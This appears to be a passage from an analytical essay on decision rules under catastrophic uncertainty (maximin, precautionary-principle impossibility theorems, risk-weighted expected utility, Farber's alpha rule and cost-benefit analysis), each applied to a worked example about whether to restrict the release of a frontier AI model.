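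If Friedman is right that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist, then the problem the worst-case rule is meant to solve doesn't exist either. On his view, people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign, so someone who drives instead of flying, or takes a dangerous job, has in effect put a number on the danger, and so has an official who restricts an AI model. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean that the dogs never face uncertainty. An inferred probability describes the chooser and may have no basis in fact. Sunstein doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

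Sunstein's reply probably won't satisfy Friedman's side. They need to claim only that an official has to choose anyway and will choose more consistently by using a numerical estimate, even an inaccurate one. Sunstein shows that such an estimate can be badly founded, but not that ignoring it leads to better decisions. He says the formal literature is inconclusive and has not ruled out maximin as a rational response to uncertainty.

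Sunstein concedes most to the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often estimate a probability from past frequencies or other evidence, and when they can't, they can usually give a range, such as a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe. If so, an argument for maximin that depends on having no probabilities applies only to exotic cases. Sunstein accepts this but thinks that such cases do occur and that some exist now. His main candidates are the early stages of a pandemic and the arrival of a new technology.

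### When Sunstein would use maximin

Even in those cases, Sunstein doesn't think regulators should always follow the rule. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards with catastrophic outcomes and unknown probabilities, and an equal number with outcomes that range from bad to extremely bad and probabilities from 1% to 90%. The society can eliminate any hazard, but at a high cost. Under maximin, it would start with the catastrophic hazards, and eliminating even one might leave it poor and unable to deal with an extremely bad hazard that has a 90% chance of occurring.

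The example is more awkward for maximin than Sunstein's account suggests, because the rule's recommendation depends on how officials divide up the problem. Suppose there are ten equally terrible catastrophes and the budget is enough to prevent only one. If officials consider each hazard separately, maximin favours eliminating it. If they consider the budget as a whole, eliminating one hazard leaves nine, so the worst possible outcome is as bad as before and maximin gives them no reason to spend the money on any of them.

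Sunstein proposes instead that regulators compare payoffs roughly, without probabilities, by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first. That seems sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but much less so if that difference is slight and 15 is far better than 10. To use this method, regulators need at least a rough idea of how much better or worse each outcome is, not just a ranking.

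He finds some indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing goods. Most subjects preferred maximising the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum, over either maximising the average alone or following Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off. This is evidence of what people find fair, which may not be a good guide to what a regulator should do about an unknown risk.

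Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the options don't differ hugely in their possible gains, and following the rule doesn't cause extremely large losses. The release example clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the other two, or Rawls's condition on gains, depends on what benefits would be lost. Sunstein warns regulators to consider the best cases of new technologies too, because some may be close to miraculous.

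He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI, pandemics and climate change as examples. He is willing to accept that society may take too many precautions as a result. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks about the gains from AI unless strong measures can stop well short of eliminating the worst case. Compulsory testing and tight security for model weights would fit his conclusion better than a permanent ban on new models.

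### Peterson's two theorems

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions with potentially fatal outcomes. He supported this with two impossibility theorems, each showing that a precautionary rule leads to a contradiction when combined with some plausible requirements on rational choice. Peterson's rules use only judgements about which outcomes are more likely, but percentages make the reasoning easier to follow.

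One of Peterson's rules compares options by their chance of catastrophe alone. The option with the lower chance is better, and options with the same chance are equally good. If two policies each have a 1% chance of catastrophe, they are therefore equally good under the rule, even if Policy A has a 60% chance of a large benefit and a 39% chance of a small one, while Policy B has those two chances reversed. But Peterson also accepts a requirement he calls covariance: other things being equal, an option improves when probability shifts from a worse outcome to a better one. Policy A differs from Policy B only by such a shift, so covariance makes A better. This contradicts the rule, so nobody can consistently accept both.

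A supporter of precaution can avoid this objection by comparing chances of catastrophe first and using the other outcomes to break ties, which would lead them to choose policy A. But exact ties are rare. If policy A's chance of catastrophe were 1.0001% instead of 1%, this supporter would have to choose policy B, even if A's large benefit were a cure for cancer.

Peterson's other theorem concerns a milder rule that avoids such extremes. The rule tells a decision-maker to prefer the option with the lower chance of catastrophe only if the difference is large enough to matter, the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. He combined it with two standard requirements, that preferences put all the options in a consistent order and that an option with results at least as good in every possible situation is never worse. He then added a new requirement, the Archimedean condition,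 under which some change in the chance of a catastrophe can exactly balance a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates the Archimedean condition with four payoffs, +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a 25% chance. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average payoff by half a unit, and moving 10 points from −10 to −5 raises it by the same amount, so the two changes cancel out. If −10 stands for a catastrophe, the condition requires that some trade of this kind be possible.

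*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) strengthens the theorem and makes the source of the conflict easier to see. It assumes only a weaker Archimedean condition, that better chances of ordinary benefits can at least offset some increase in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the precautionary rule counts a difference in risk once it reaches half a percentage point. A government starts with a policy that has a 1% chance of catastrophe. It then considers policies with chances of 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.6%, each with enough extra benefit to make it at least as good as the one before. If preferences are transitive, the policy at 1.6% must be at least as good as the policy at 1%. But their risks differ by 0.6 points, so the precautionary rule requires the government to prefer the policy at 1%.

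A government could avoid this by setting a fixed ceiling on the risk of catastrophe instead of comparing differences. But Stefánsson shows that regulators might then approve each of several farm chemicals separately and reject them as a group, because each falls below the ceiling while the whole set exceeds it, even if the chemicals do not interact. To avoid this inconsistency, regulators would have to assess together every product they might ever consider. They could instead keep a running total of risk, as the argument about repeated exposure to ruin suggests, but whether they approved an AI model would then depend on how many others had come before it.

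### Boyer-Kassem's reply and Stewart's generalisation

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but disputes his assumptions. He argues that supporters of precaution have no reason to accept the Archimedean condition, because they separate catastrophes from ordinary losses on the grounds that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe. On this view, a person who refuses such trades is not incoherent, because they never accepted the condition. After Peterson replied, Boyer-Kassem defended the same position in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Peterson has acknowledged that the intuition behind the condition is at odds with precaution.

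He also objects that the condition treats all outcomes as commensurable, or measurable on a common scale of value. Many people think it unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another, and a theory that assumes such a balance rules out their view from the start.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's mild rule considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear power plant. Suppose one repair would kill the crew in a single scenario with a 10% chance, and the other would kill them in eight scenarios with a 3% chance each. The second repair is more than twice as likely to kill the crew, at 24% in total, but the rule compares 10% with 3% and selects it. Stefánsson answers that scenarios with the same results should count as one, so the rule would compare 10% with 24% and select the first repair. He concedes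 that cases with several different catastrophes might still be a problem, and so treats the rule as a special case for options with one possible catastrophe each. This is enough for his purpose, because a general principle cannot be right if it gives wrong answers in its simplest cases.

Boyer-Kassem's last objection is that Peterson assumes the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, but the strongest cases for precaution may be those in which nobody can, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. The objection limits what the theorems prove, though it is little help to a regulator. Stefánsson points out that no one has yet produced a precise and plausible decision rule for such cases, precautionary or otherwise.

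In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), the philosopher Rush Stewart tested whether uncertainty and incommensurable values rescue the precautionary principle. He dropped Peterson's requirement that people can rank all options from best to worst and judge which of any two events is more likely. He assumed only that a person can identify at least one acceptable choice in a given set of options. Two options can both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because neither is better and no common scale exists for comparing them.

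The contradictions remain. In Stewart's version of the case with equal chances of catastrophe, both policies are acceptable under the precautionary rule, but only the better one is acceptable under covariance. His version of the Archimedean condition is even weaker than Stefánsson's. It requires only that, in at least one pair of options, a person may choose the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. The mild precautionary rule forbids that choice in every such pair.

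Stewart's result rules out the reply that the theorems fail because people are too uncertain or their values too diverse, but it doesn't defeat Boyer-Kassem's main point. Someone who thinks that no benefit can justify a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe can consistently reject even Stewart's very weak condition. The theorems therefore show how much a supporter of precaution has to give up, but not that precaution is irrational. Stefánsson thinks few people will want to give up that much. He observes that most people who know of the warnings about catastrophic AI risk still support AI research because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses.

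### What a defender can still hold

Maximin conflicts with covariance more sharply than Peterson's rules do. If one policy has a 1% chance of a catastrophe and another has a 50% chance of the same catastrophe, maximin treats them as equally good. But its supporters intend it for cases where nobody can compare the chances, and Stefánsson says his results don't apply to such complete ignorance. A defender can therefore keep maximin for those cases and accept that they are rare. Stefánsson thinks they almost never occur.

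Stewart describes a more useful position, which considers trade-offs before caution. It uses expected value, the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. When the evidence supports a range of probabilities, the decision-maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range. If several options remain, the decision-maker chooses the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Decision theorists call this second step gamma-maximin.

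In the release example, suppose experts can say only that p lies between 1% and 5%. At 1%, the expected value is 89 for general release and about 39 for restriction. At 5%, it is 45 for release and 35.5 for restriction. Release is better throughout the range, so the decision-maker discards restriction, which plain maximin would have selected. Now suppose the range is 1% to 30%. At 30%, the expected value is −230 for release and 13 for restriction. Each option is best somewhere in the range, so the decision-maker keeps both, and the cautious choice is restriction because its lowest expected value is 13, compared with −230 for release. If the experts cannot exclude any value of p, the procedure gives the same answer as maximin.

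This keeps a role for the worst case without letting it override a clear advantage on the other side. It also makes the decision depend heavily on the width of the range. An expert who persuades the government that p might be as high as 30%, rather than at most 5%, can reverse the decision without claiming that 30% is likely. Paul Bartha and his co-authors prefer the opposite order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. Stewart notes that some people will dislike any strict order, because a very large gain in safety seems worth a small loss of benefit, and vice versa.

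### The pull of vivid scenarios

All of these procedures begin with a list of possible outcomes that someone has to write. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) examines how policymakers do this for AI and other new technologies. It describes a shift from probabilistic thinking to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, in which planners imagine what could happen and study its effects without estimating its chances. Striking scenarios can then get more attention than likely ones. Montgomery and Nelson's example is the story of an AI system that exterminates humanity to make paperclips, which they consider extraordinarily implausible and a distraction from more likely dangers.

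A detailed scenario cannot be more probable than any one of its parts, but it may feel more convincing. For example, a story in which a model escapes its developer, copies itself across the internet and then shuts down a power grid may be easier to believe than the claim that a model shuts down a power grid. If each of the three steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have a probability of 12.5%. Frightening scenarios also lead people to confuse being vulnerable to an event with being likely to experience it.

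Plans for the wrong scenario can do damage. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Preparing for such an attack encouraged governments to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which increased the danger of an accidental launch. They also blame the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion on the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty.

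These critics of the worst-case rule don't conclude that planners should return to probabilities alone. Before September 11, US agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons but did not act on them, because they thought the plot highly unlikely. People who rely on probabilities tend to treat small ones as zero and to consider only outcomes they already know. Imagined cases can correct this. In 2001, a simulated smallpox attack called Dark Winter exposed a shortage of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. Those lessons were useful even if no such attack ever happened.

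Montgomery and Nelson would therefore keep the scenarios, but they want planners to use several at once, include ordinary ones, consult technical experts, and avoid unrealistic assumptions about what technology or organisations can do. Their advice on technology is the hardest to apply. A planner in 2020 who allowed for only modest advances in machine learning might well have left out the general-purpose chatbots that came into wide use within three years.

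This discipline helps contingency planning more than it helps maximin. A government that prepares only for an exotic disaster can correct the mistake by also planning for more common ones. Someone who follows maximin looks only at the worst scenario on the list, so adding ordinary ones would not change the decision.

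## The case for giving bad outcomes extra weight

A decision-maker can be cautious without using maximin, by considering every outcome but giving bad ones more weight than their probability alone would justify. People often choose this way for themselves. Someone might prefer two units of some good for certain to an even chance of five or nothing, although the gamble yields 2.5 units on average. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an influential theory that allows such a choice to be rational. She has also argued that policymakers should be cautious in this way when they cannot find out what the people who bear a risk think of it.

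### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, starts from the two usual ingredients of a decision, the value of each outcome (its utility) and its probability, and adds an attitude to risk. A risk function, r, represents this attitude by converting the probability of doing better into the weight that the improvement receives. For an option with two possible outcomes, take the worse value and add r(q) times the difference between the better and the worse, where q is the probability of the better outcome:

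risk-weighted expected utility = worse + r(q) × (better − worse)

The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the decision-maker is cautious.

In the release example, q is 1 − p, the probability that defenders keep up. Suppose p is 4%. The expected value is 56 for general release and 36.4 for restriction, so someone who maximises expected value would release the model. With r(q) = q², the weight on the better outcome falls from 0.96 to 0.9216. Release is then worth −1,000 + 0.9216 × 1,100, or about 13.8, and restriction is worth −50 + 0.9216 × 90, or about 32.9, so the cautious decision-maker restricts the model. The threshold for restricting it is a p of about 3.0%, compared with about 5.9% for someone who maximises expected value.

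With a squared risk function, a disaster that has a small probability p receives a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², which is just under 2p. Someone with this risk function therefore chooses roughly as if disaster were twice as likely as they believe.

If an option has more than two outcomes, the decision-maker starts with the value of the worst and adds each successive improvement multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's example is a job at a start-up company with four possible results, worth 1, 4, 6 and 7, whose probabilities are 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. The expected value is 4.01. With r(q) = q², the risk-weighted value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1. All four results count, but the 1% chance of the best one adds only 0.0001.

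Economists usually explain caution differently, by supposing that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last. This explains many choices, but not a pair that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the money makes both choices maximise expected utility, but a cautious risk function can allow both. If r(q) = q² and the value of a sum is the square root of its size in millions of dollars, the certain $1 million scores 1 and the lottery scores 0.992, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012.

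Defenders of expected utility can reply that people also care about regret, since losing a lottery hurts more after turning down a guaranteed million. If so, the original description of the outcomes should have included regret. Pettigrew and Briggs have gone further and argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak rejects this charge in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew explains that he later came to agree with Buchak that rationality permits many attitudes to risk.

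Even a cautious person has less reason for caution when they face the same gamble many times. A coin flip for $10 or nothing might look worse to them than a certain $4, but a long series of flips will almost certainly yield close to $5 a flip. Buchak therefore thinks people should evaluate a series of choices as a whole. A regulator could do this for many small, unrelated risks, such as minor bugs in separate products. The risks from releasing frontier models probably don't average out so well, because the same weakness in the world's defences might expose it to all of them, and no later success would make up for a catastrophe.

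### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

If many attitudes to risk are reasonable, a government needs a way to choose among them. Buchak proposes the Risk Principle, under which someone who chooses for another person should use that person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. The aim is to "take only the risks that no one could reasonably reject".

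She compares this with driving a carpool. A driver who finds that the rear seatbelts don't work should ask the passengers before driving with them broken, but doesn't need permission to repair them and arrive late. This seems right even if everyone would have preferred to leave on time. Choosing ice cream for a friend is different, because neither chocolate nor vanilla is the default, and a vague memory of what the friend once ordered is reason enough to pick one.

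Buchak applies the principle to climate policy with a deliberately simple model. An "industrious" policy has a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and a 95% chance of a good outcome worth 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1% but reduces the value of the good outcome to 0. The expected value for future people is −25 under the industrious policy and −100 under the precautionary one. But if r(q) = q^2.5, the figures become about −764 and −248, and the precautionary policy is clearly better. Nobody knows what future people's attitudes to risk will be, so under the Risk Principle we attribute the cautious preference to them.

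In this model, present people suffer less from the warming than future people do. They value it at −1,000 and prefer the industrious policy. Buchak argues that their preference cannot prevail, because future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake. This step depends on how cautious the planner assumes future people are. Suppose the two groups are the same size, present people maximise expected value, and the planner adds up how strongly each group prefers its favoured policy. If the planner assumes r(q) = q^2.5 for future people, their preference for precaution outweighs the opposing one by about 516 to 435, but with r(q) = q² it is the weaker of the two, at 325 to 435.

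The limits of reasonable caution therefore matter a great deal. Buchak suggests that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much as the better half, but not much more, though she admits this figure is speculative. Maximin exceeds this limit because it gives the better outcomes no weight. In the release example, a risk function of the same general form as q² that just reaches the limit would lower the threshold for favouring restriction from p = 5.9% to about 2.3%, a factor of about two and a half. Experts may disagree about p by much more than that, so a better estimate of p could easily matter more than the choice of risk function.

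Other philosophers who accept risk-weighting think the Risk Principle goes too far. Richard Pettigrew, who wrote *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), points out that it would forbid a risk if there were even a one in a million chance that the person affected would reject it. He would give cautious attitudes extra influence without letting them alone decide. For example, if three of eight roped climbers would rather turn back than risk a serious fall, he thinks the leader should turn back. But he also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens consider them too dangerous. His version suits decisions about AI better, because some reasonable person would probably object to almost any release.

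### An alternative to the precautionary principle

Buchak offers her view as a replacement for the strong precautionary principle. Both recommend giving up substantial benefits to guard against unlikely disasters, but under her view a precaution can sacrifice too much. In the release example with p at 4% and r(q) = q², the cautious decision-maker restricts the model because a successful release is worth only 100. If it were worth more than about 121, the same decision-maker would release the model, but someone following maximin would still restrict it.

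Risk-weighting also avoids sudden jumps. A precautionary principle that applies only to "serious" harm can require drastic measures against a harm just above the threshold and none against one just below it. With risk-weighting, a slightly worse harm makes an option slightly less attractive, and the same rule covers trivial and catastrophic risks.

Peterson's theorems also don't rule out risk-weighting if r always rises with q, because it then satisfies both covariance and the Archimedean condition. People who would accept no added risk of catastrophe, whatever the ordinary benefit, will see this as a reason to reject risk-weighting, but for everyone else it is an advantage.

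Buchak doesn't settle what a group should do when its members disagree about the probabilities, though she notes that even a low estimate might justify precaution if every model supports it. She also leaves open what to do when a policy might bring wonderful results for present people and terrible ones for future people. Frontier AI could raise both problems at once.

### Caution without probabilities

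Risk-weighting needs a value for q. For cases where nobody can supply one, Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) proposes the α-precautionary principle, which scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes: α × worst + (1 − α) × best. The weight α runs from 0 for complete optimism to 1 for complete pessimism, which is equivalent to maximin.

Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, developed the principle partly because the probabilities of extreme events are especially hard to estimate. Past data include few or no such events, and in a system with strong feedback they may be much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. For example, turning up an amplifier that is already close to feeding back can produce a shriek, while turning it down by the same amount changes little.

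In the release example, general release scores 100 − 1,100α and restriction scores 40 − 90α, so restriction wins once α passes about 0.059. Even someone who gave the best case 15 times as much weight as the worst would restrict the model. The threshold matches the one for p under expected value because α takes the place of p in the calculation. But p is a claim about the world that evidence might correct, while α is the weight someone chooses to give the worst case.

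The result also depends on the outcomes that officials put into the formula. If the best outcome of general release were worth 2,000 instead of 100, restriction would score higher only when α was above about 0.67. Farber sees little upside to unchecked climate change, so almost any α supports strong action against it. For nanotechnology, which might bring new cancer treatments and cheap clean water, he recommends safety research and limits on public exposure but not a halt to development. On the optimistic view of its benefits, frontier AI resembles nanotechnology more than climate change.

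His climate calculation shows how much the worst case can matter. He sets α at only 0.01, assumes a best case in which warming brings a $1 trillion benefit and a worst case in which it causes a $1,000 trillion loss, and calculates that doing nothing would cost about $9 trillion. But he bases the worst case on an estimate of 10^16 dollars, which is $10,000 trillion. Correcting this error raises the cost to about $99 trillion. That strengthens his case for action, but it also shows that the result changes almost in proportion to a figure nobody can measure.

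Officials often have some evidence, and Farber's method can use it. He uses α to take a weighted average of the expected results from the most pessimistic and most optimistic models. Suppose again that experts place p in the release example between 1% and 30%. If officials average the expected values at the two ends of that range in this way, restriction is better only when α is above about 0.17, roughly three times the earlier threshold. If the range were 1% to 5%, α would make no difference, because release is better at every value in that range.

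Farber wants politicians and senior officials to set α by answering three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic should the government be in balancing them? He argues that this makes the value judgement explicit to the people responsible for it instead of hiding it in technical analysis. A body such as the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, could publish benchmark values of α and question agencies that depart from them.

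This seems better than leaving the choice to developers, who profit from a release but bear only part of the damage if it goes badly. But officials have biases too. They may set α too high because the public may blame them for an attack that a released model made possible, but never learn of a treatment that a restricted model would have helped to discover. An agency could also pick whichever value supports the decision it already prefers. Publishing the threshold would help, because voters who know that release makes sense only if α is below 0.059 can judge whether the government is being that optimistic.

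### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew argues that giving bad outcomes extra weight can count against reducing the risk of human extinction, because some futures could be worse than extinction.

His model has four possible futures. Humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of flourishing for a billion years, a one in 10 million chance of living in misery for a billion years, and a 1% chance of dying out within a century. Otherwise, its future has middling value. The miserable future is as bad as the flourishing one is good. He compares two imaginary charities. One lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other raises the probability of a painless extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

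On expected value, the first charity does far more good, but the second scores higher with r(q) = q^1.5, which is less cautious than squaring. Reducing the risk of extinction makes both the flourishing future and the miserable future more likely. This risk function shrinks the weight on the flourishing future from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, and raises the weight on the miserable future from one in 10 million to about one in 7 million. Misery therefore counts nearly five times as much as flourishing, although it is 100 times less likely.

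Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this result. He directs it at longtermists, who give priority to improving the very long-term future and usually argue from expected value. He takes no position on which premise to give up. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject either the way longtermists value outcomes or risk-weighting itself.

The result also depends on the flourishing future being very unlikely. If its probability were one half and the probability of the miserable future stayed at one in 10 million, the same cautious person would strongly favour reducing the risk of extinction. Pettigrew finds that the result for r(q) = q^1.5 would also reverse if the flourishing future were about two and a half times as valuable, for instance because artistic and intellectual achievements were counted as well as happiness. More cautious people would need a larger increase.

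Buchak's climate argument avoids most of this difficulty because it covers only people living in the next 200 years or so. A regulator who weighed an AI model's risks over a similar period would rarely need to compare extinction with a billion years of misery. But anyone who uses risk-weighting to argue for preventing extinction has to consider whether some other outcome would be worse.

### Mogensen's objection and the replies

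Pettigrew applies a risk function to the total welfare of everyone affected. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that this doesn't respect those people's attitudes to risk, although respecting those attitudes was the reason for caution.

The working-paper version, Mogensen (2022), gives an example in which two people, each with the risk function q², can either keep 5 units of welfare each or let a coin decide which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. The total is certain either way, at 10 without the coin and 11 with it, so risk-weighting the total favours the coin flip. But each person values the flip at only 0.5² × 11, or 2.75, and would much rather keep the 5. A planner who flipped the coin on this basis would override both people's caution, which the risk-weighting was meant to respect.

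The same problem could arise with a released model. Suppose regulators could predict almost exactly how much money criminals would steal with the model's help, but not from whom. The total loss would be nearly certain, so applying a risk function to it would add almost no caution. Yet each member of the public would face a small chance of losing their savings, and many might want extra protection. To respect their attitudes to risk, regulators would have to risk-weight each person's prospects before adding up the results.

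Pettigrew answers that a planner needs to justify only the choice of risk function to the people affected. The values of the outcomes come from the correct moral theory and the probabilities from the evidence, so neither depends on those people's attitudes. Mogensen doubts that this is enough. If both people would rather not flip the coin, they will take little comfort from knowing that the planner used their own risk function in deciding to flip it. He adds that if only the goodness of outcomes matters, as consequentialists hold, there is no moral reason to favour the affected people's risk functions over other reasonable ones.

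Risk-weighting each person's prospects separately works less well for the distant future, because today's choices influence who will exist. According to Mogensen, a person who exists in only some outcomes has no welfare level in the others, so nobody can calculate the value of the gamble for them. Counting non-existence as zero welfare would avoid this problem, but he does not find that credible. Considering only people who will exist whatever happens would also avoid it, but would leave out nearly everyone in the distant future.

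A planner could also work out the prospects of each possible population separately and then risk-weight the results. Mogensen shows that this method can give badly wrong results. In his example, an option's score falls from 6.67 to 4.56 only because one possible outcome includes an extra person with a life worth living. With the extra person, two outcomes contain the same population, so the planner has to merge them before risk-weighting, and the method counts the same uncertainty differently.

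In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) question whether planners need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They also argue that a version of the non-identity problem weakens the case for doing so with future people. The problem usually concerns people who exist only because of a choice. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the choice wronged them, even if a different choice would have led to happier people living instead.

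These objections weaken the case for caution on behalf of distant generations much more than the case for caution about the next few years. Most of the people whom a cyberattack would harm next year are already alive, so their existence doesn't depend on whether a developer releases its model. But a government can also ask these people how much risk they would accept, and what benefits they would give up to avoid it. Under the Risk Principle, once the government has good evidence of their attitudes, it should use those attitudes, even if they are less cautious than the default.

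## The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Supporters of ordinary cost-benefit analysis think that catastrophes need no special principle or extra weight, because their size already makes them count heavily in the calculation. They say officials should estimate how likely each outcome is, how much good or harm it would do and what each policy would cost, and then choose the policy with the highest expected value. On this view, a government that neglects catastrophic risks has done the calculation badly or not at all, and should do it honestly.

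### The threshold in the release example

In the release example, multiplying each payoff by its probability gives these expected values:

release = 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

restriction = 40(1 − p) − 50p = 40 − 90p

The two are equal when 100 − 1,100p = 40 − 90p, which gives p of about 5.9%. The decision-maker should release the model if p is below that figure and restrict it if p is above.

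Comparing the losses from each mistake gives the same answer. Restricting the model loses society 60 units if defenders would have kept up, and releasing it loses 950 units if attackers gain the advantage. The second loss is nearly 16 times the first, so release is the better choice only if defenders are at least that many times as likely to keep up as to fall behind.

The threshold also depends on other measures. The contingency plan described earlier costs 3 units and cuts the loss from a bad release to 400. With the plan in place, release is worth 97 − 500p, and the threshold rises to about 13.9%. A government that prepares well can therefore justify releasing a model that it would otherwise have to restrict.

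Small errors in p do little damage near the threshold. An official who estimates p at 5% when it is really 7% will release the model, but the expected loss from this mistake is only about 11 units. If p is really 30%, the expected loss from the same decision is 243 units. Avoiding large errors is therefore much more important than avoiding small ones, although it is disputed whether anyone can avoid even large errors when estimating p for AI.

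### What a standard calculation supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's usual cost-benefit methods to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and conclude that the government should spend far more on preventing all three. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their risk estimates for the next 100 years, mostly taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

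Cost-benefit analysis requires a price for reducing the risk of death. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies estimate these amounts mainly from the extra wages workers receive in dangerous jobs.

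Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that they expect to reduce the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this prevents about 181,500 expected deaths.
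3. At $7 million each, near the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid all the costs at the start and received all the benefits at the end, reduces this to $646 billion.

The measures would cost less than $400 billion, so they pass the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley consider the assumptions behind this result conservative. If the measures reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, then with a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

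This calculation doesn't depend on distant generations. About 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive, and their share of the $646 billion benefit is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The authors think this makes the case more suitable for a democracy than the longtermist one. If a government treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad, it might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters wouldn't accept that.

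The least secure input is the claim that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This is an informed guess, which Shulman and Thornley defend by imagining a huge number of worlds that match the available evidence and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their conservative figures, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the risk they assume. But if the true risk were a tenth as large, the measures would have to remove a third of it to break even.

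The paper's argument about pandemics doesn't rely on such guesses. It cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics of that severity have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to remove only a fifth of the risk. There is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate their risk.

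The calculation is also of little use for deciding whether to restrict AI. Of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, mostly research, although AI is the largest of the three risks. The calculation leaves out what society would lose if governments withheld frontier models, though the authors mention that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases, which they count among the burdens of a strongly longtermist policy. Their argument therefore supports spending on protection, but justifying restrictions on a model would require a separate calculation that includes the lost benefits.

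### Circular A-4 and the precautionary principle

US agencies often don't attempt such calculations. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) observed that some climate models behind federal estimates left out extreme warming, and that no public regulatory assessment had tried to value the prevention of bioterrorism or the regulation of misaligned AI. He proposed amending Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance on regulatory analysis, so that agencies would quantify catastrophic risks as far as possible and also justify their policies in words. Because the circular covers only formal rules, he also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field.

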